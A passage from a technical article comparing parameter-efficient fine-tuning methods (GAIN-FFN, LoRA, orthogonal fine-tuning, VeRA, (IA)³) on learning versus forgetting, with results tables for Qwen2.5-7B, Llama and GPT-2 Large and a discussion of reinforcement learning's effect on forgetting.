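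EWC brings LoRA close to GAIN-FFN at 0.003. GAIN-FFN is ahead by 0.4 points on learning and 1.4 on the final change, but changing the domain order moved rank-1 LoRA's final change by 5.7 points, so the two are best treated as tied. LoRA with replay did better than either, finishing 7 points ahead of GAIN-FFN at 0.003, which learned nearly as much. LoRA with replay and GAIN-FFN had appeared level on earlier domains because that comparison used GAIN-FFN at 0.001, where it learns less.

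### An independent test with rotations

Huang and colleagues included a third kind of update in PEFT-Arena, their comparison of adapter methods after one stage of training. Orthogonal fine-tuning neither adds a low-rank matrix nor rescales W's columns separately. It rotates them all together:

W → RW

R is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every column and the angle between any two. For example, if

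R = [[0.8, −0.6], [0.6, 0.8]]

then the column (1, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.6) and the column (0, 2) becomes (−1.2, 1.6). Their lengths are still 1 and 2, and they are still at right angles. The singular values of W do not change either.

Ordinary training steps would soon spoil these properties, so the method trains a different matrix, Q, and computes R from it. *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (2025) gives the formula, known as the Cayley transform:

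R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, where Qᵀ = −Q

The condition on Q means each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Any such Q gives an orthogonal R, and Q = 0 leaves W unchanged. The rotation above comes from Q = [[0, −1/3], [1/3, 0]].

A full rotation of a large matrix would need too many trained numbers. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (2023), which introduced the method for image generators, therefore splits R into blocks along the diagonal, so entries mix only within small groups. A block of size b needs b(b − 1)/2 trained numbers. For a matrix with columns of 1,280 entries, 40 blocks of size 32 need 19,840, about the same as a rank-8 LoRA adapter on GPT-2 Large's W_O (20,480).

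The table shows changes in accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points. "General" is average accuracy on the three general benchmarks. KeepLoRA is a LoRA variant that keeps its updates out of W's strongest directions.

| Method | Mathematics | General, after mathematics | Medicine | General, after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +15.3 | −12.7 | +7.3 | −12.6 |
| Orthogonal, block size 16 | +7.0 | −4.4 | −0.2 | −1.9 |
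| Orthogonal, block size 32 | +11.6 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −4.6 |
| Orthogonal, block size 64 | +10.9 | −11.0 | +3.1 | −7.9 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | +7.0 | −5.3 | +0.8 | −10.6 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.2 | −7.8 | +1.6 | −10.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +10.1 | −8.8 | +3.1 | −11.5 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | +5.2 | −3.2 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| VeRA | +4.1 | +0.3 | −17.9 | 0.0 |
| (IA)³ | −0.2 | −2.3 | −16.3 | +1.3 |

Orthogonal fine-tuning with blocks of 32 looks best in mathematics, where it learned more than LoRA at any of these ranks and lost only 2.6 points of general accuracy. But Huang and colleagues ran each setting once, and the neighbouring block sizes suggest that this run was partly lucky. With blocks of 64, the model learned slightly less and lost 11.0 points. With blocks of 16, it learned as much as with rank-4 LoRA and lost only 0.9 points less. The medical results are more convincing, because orthogonal fine-tuning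 also did better there at equal learning. With blocks of 64, it gained 3.1 points, the same as rank-32 LoRA, but lost 7.9 points of general accuracy instead of 11.5.

On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, orthogonal fine-tuning lost much of its lead. After training on mathematics, orthogonal fine-tuning with blocks of 32 gained about 3 points in mathematics and lost 12.3 in general accuracy, while full fine-tuning gained about 6 and lost 13.2. After medical training, VeRA lost 0.8 points in medicine and 4.1 in general accuracy, while orthogonal fine-tuning lost 1.9 and 12.5. Huang and colleagues say that orthogonal fine-tuning often has the best trade-off, which is reasonable for Qwen but overstates its performance on Llama.

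Rotation's success on Qwen is also relevant to the explanation for GAIN. Rotation keeps the strengths in W but turns W's output directions, and Yao and colleagues blame that kind of change for forgetting.

The results for (IA)³ and VeRA are hard to interpret because their learning rate may have been too low. In PEFT-Arena, Huang and colleagues used a rate of 0.0002 for every adapter. In their instruction-tuning experiments, Kopiczko and colleagues used 0.004 for VeRA, which is 20 times as high, and 0.0004 for LoRA, which is twice as high. A higher rate might have improved what (IA)³ and VeRA learned, but it might also have made them forget more.

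Qwen's accuracy on medical questions fell by more than 16 points with both (IA)³ and VeRA, and a low rate alone does not explain the drop. General accuracy held steady, so neither method had broken the model. Answer formatting is a more plausible cause, because Llama, which had learned to follow instructions before this training, lost only 2.3 points of medical accuracy with (IA)³ and 0.8 with VeRA.

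PEFT-Arena also shows that judging a method only at the end of training can mislead. When Huang and colleagues weakened the rotations in the finished block-32 model by setting their scale to 0.4, its mathematics score rose from 46.9% to 48.1% and its general score from 44.4% to 47.5%, slightly above the original model's 47.0%. Training had gone too far by both measures, so differences between finished models can partly reflect how far each one was trained past its best trade-off.

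### Why reinforcement learning narrowed the gap

Huang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers from another source. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen gained 12.3 points with full fine-tuning, 12.6 with orthogonal fine-tuning and 11.6 with LoRA. General accuracy rose by 1.3 to 1.9 points with all three methods. In medicine, no method gained as much as a point, but LoRA and full fine-tuning lost about 4 points of general accuracy, while orthogonal fine-tuning lost none.

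*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers one explanation. It found that forgetting depended on how far the model's predictions on the new task had moved from those of the original model, measured by KL divergence. Many different models can solve the same task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original because it learns from answers the model already gives. Supervised training can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have written. If reinforcement learning keeps the model close to the original whichever method updates the weights, the choice of method has less effect on forgetting.

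*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Supervised training pushes a model to cover all the example answers, while reinforcement learning pushes it to concentrate on answers that score well. In a toy model with a single cluster of answers, reinforcement learning erased more old behaviour than supervised training, as might be expected. With several clusters it erased less, probably because it could move one cluster towards the new task and leave the others in place.

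The difference in learning rates is a simpler explanation. For reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues used 0.00001 for adapters, a twentieth of the supervised rate, and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, a fiftieth. Joshi and colleagues showed how much this can matter in one test on Llama-3.1-8B, where they found supervised settings that matched the gains of reinforcement learning with essentially no loss of general ability. PEFT-Arena doesn't show whether the adapters converged because they trained on the model's own answers or because the learning rates were lower.

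### How much scaling can learn

A method that only strengthens or weakens existing features should eventually reach its limit in a domain that needs new ones. Yao and colleagues looked for this limit by testing GPT-2 Large on English and then German Wikipedia, because the model's pretraining text was almost entirely English. The table gives the full results as changes in perplexity from the pretrained model.

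| Method | English, just trained | German, before its own training | German, just trained | English, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN | −21.0% | +0.4% | −7.4% | −19.8% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | −32.9% | +18.1% | −10.5% | −12.6% |

GAIN-FFN learned some German and finished only 3.1 points behind LoRA. It also kept nearly all of its improvement in English, while LoRA lost 20 points of its own. Yao and colleagues conclude that scaling did not reach its limit here, and suggest that GPT-2 had learned some usable German from stray text in its pretraining corpus.

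The 3.1-point difference understates how much more German LoRA learned during the German stage. English training had raised LoRA's German perplexity to 118.1% of the pretrained level, and German training then lowered it to 89.5%, a fall of 24%. GAIN-FFN's fell by 8%, from 100.4% to 92.6%. Some of LoRA's improvement only repaired the earlier damage, so neither the final perplexities nor the percentage falls measure capacity cleanly. Training separate copies of the original model on German alone, with a learning-rate search for each method, would measure it cleanly.

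In the learning-rate sweep on the eight English domains, GAIN-FFN's in-domain change levelled off near −22.5%, while rank-8 LoRA reached −24.3% with Wikipedia first. This is another sign that GAIN-FFN has a limit. The difference is small, probably because GPT-2 already predicts this text fairly well. Yao and colleagues expect LoRA to do better on material unlike anything in pretraining, such as an unseen language or notation with new symbols, but they have not tested this.
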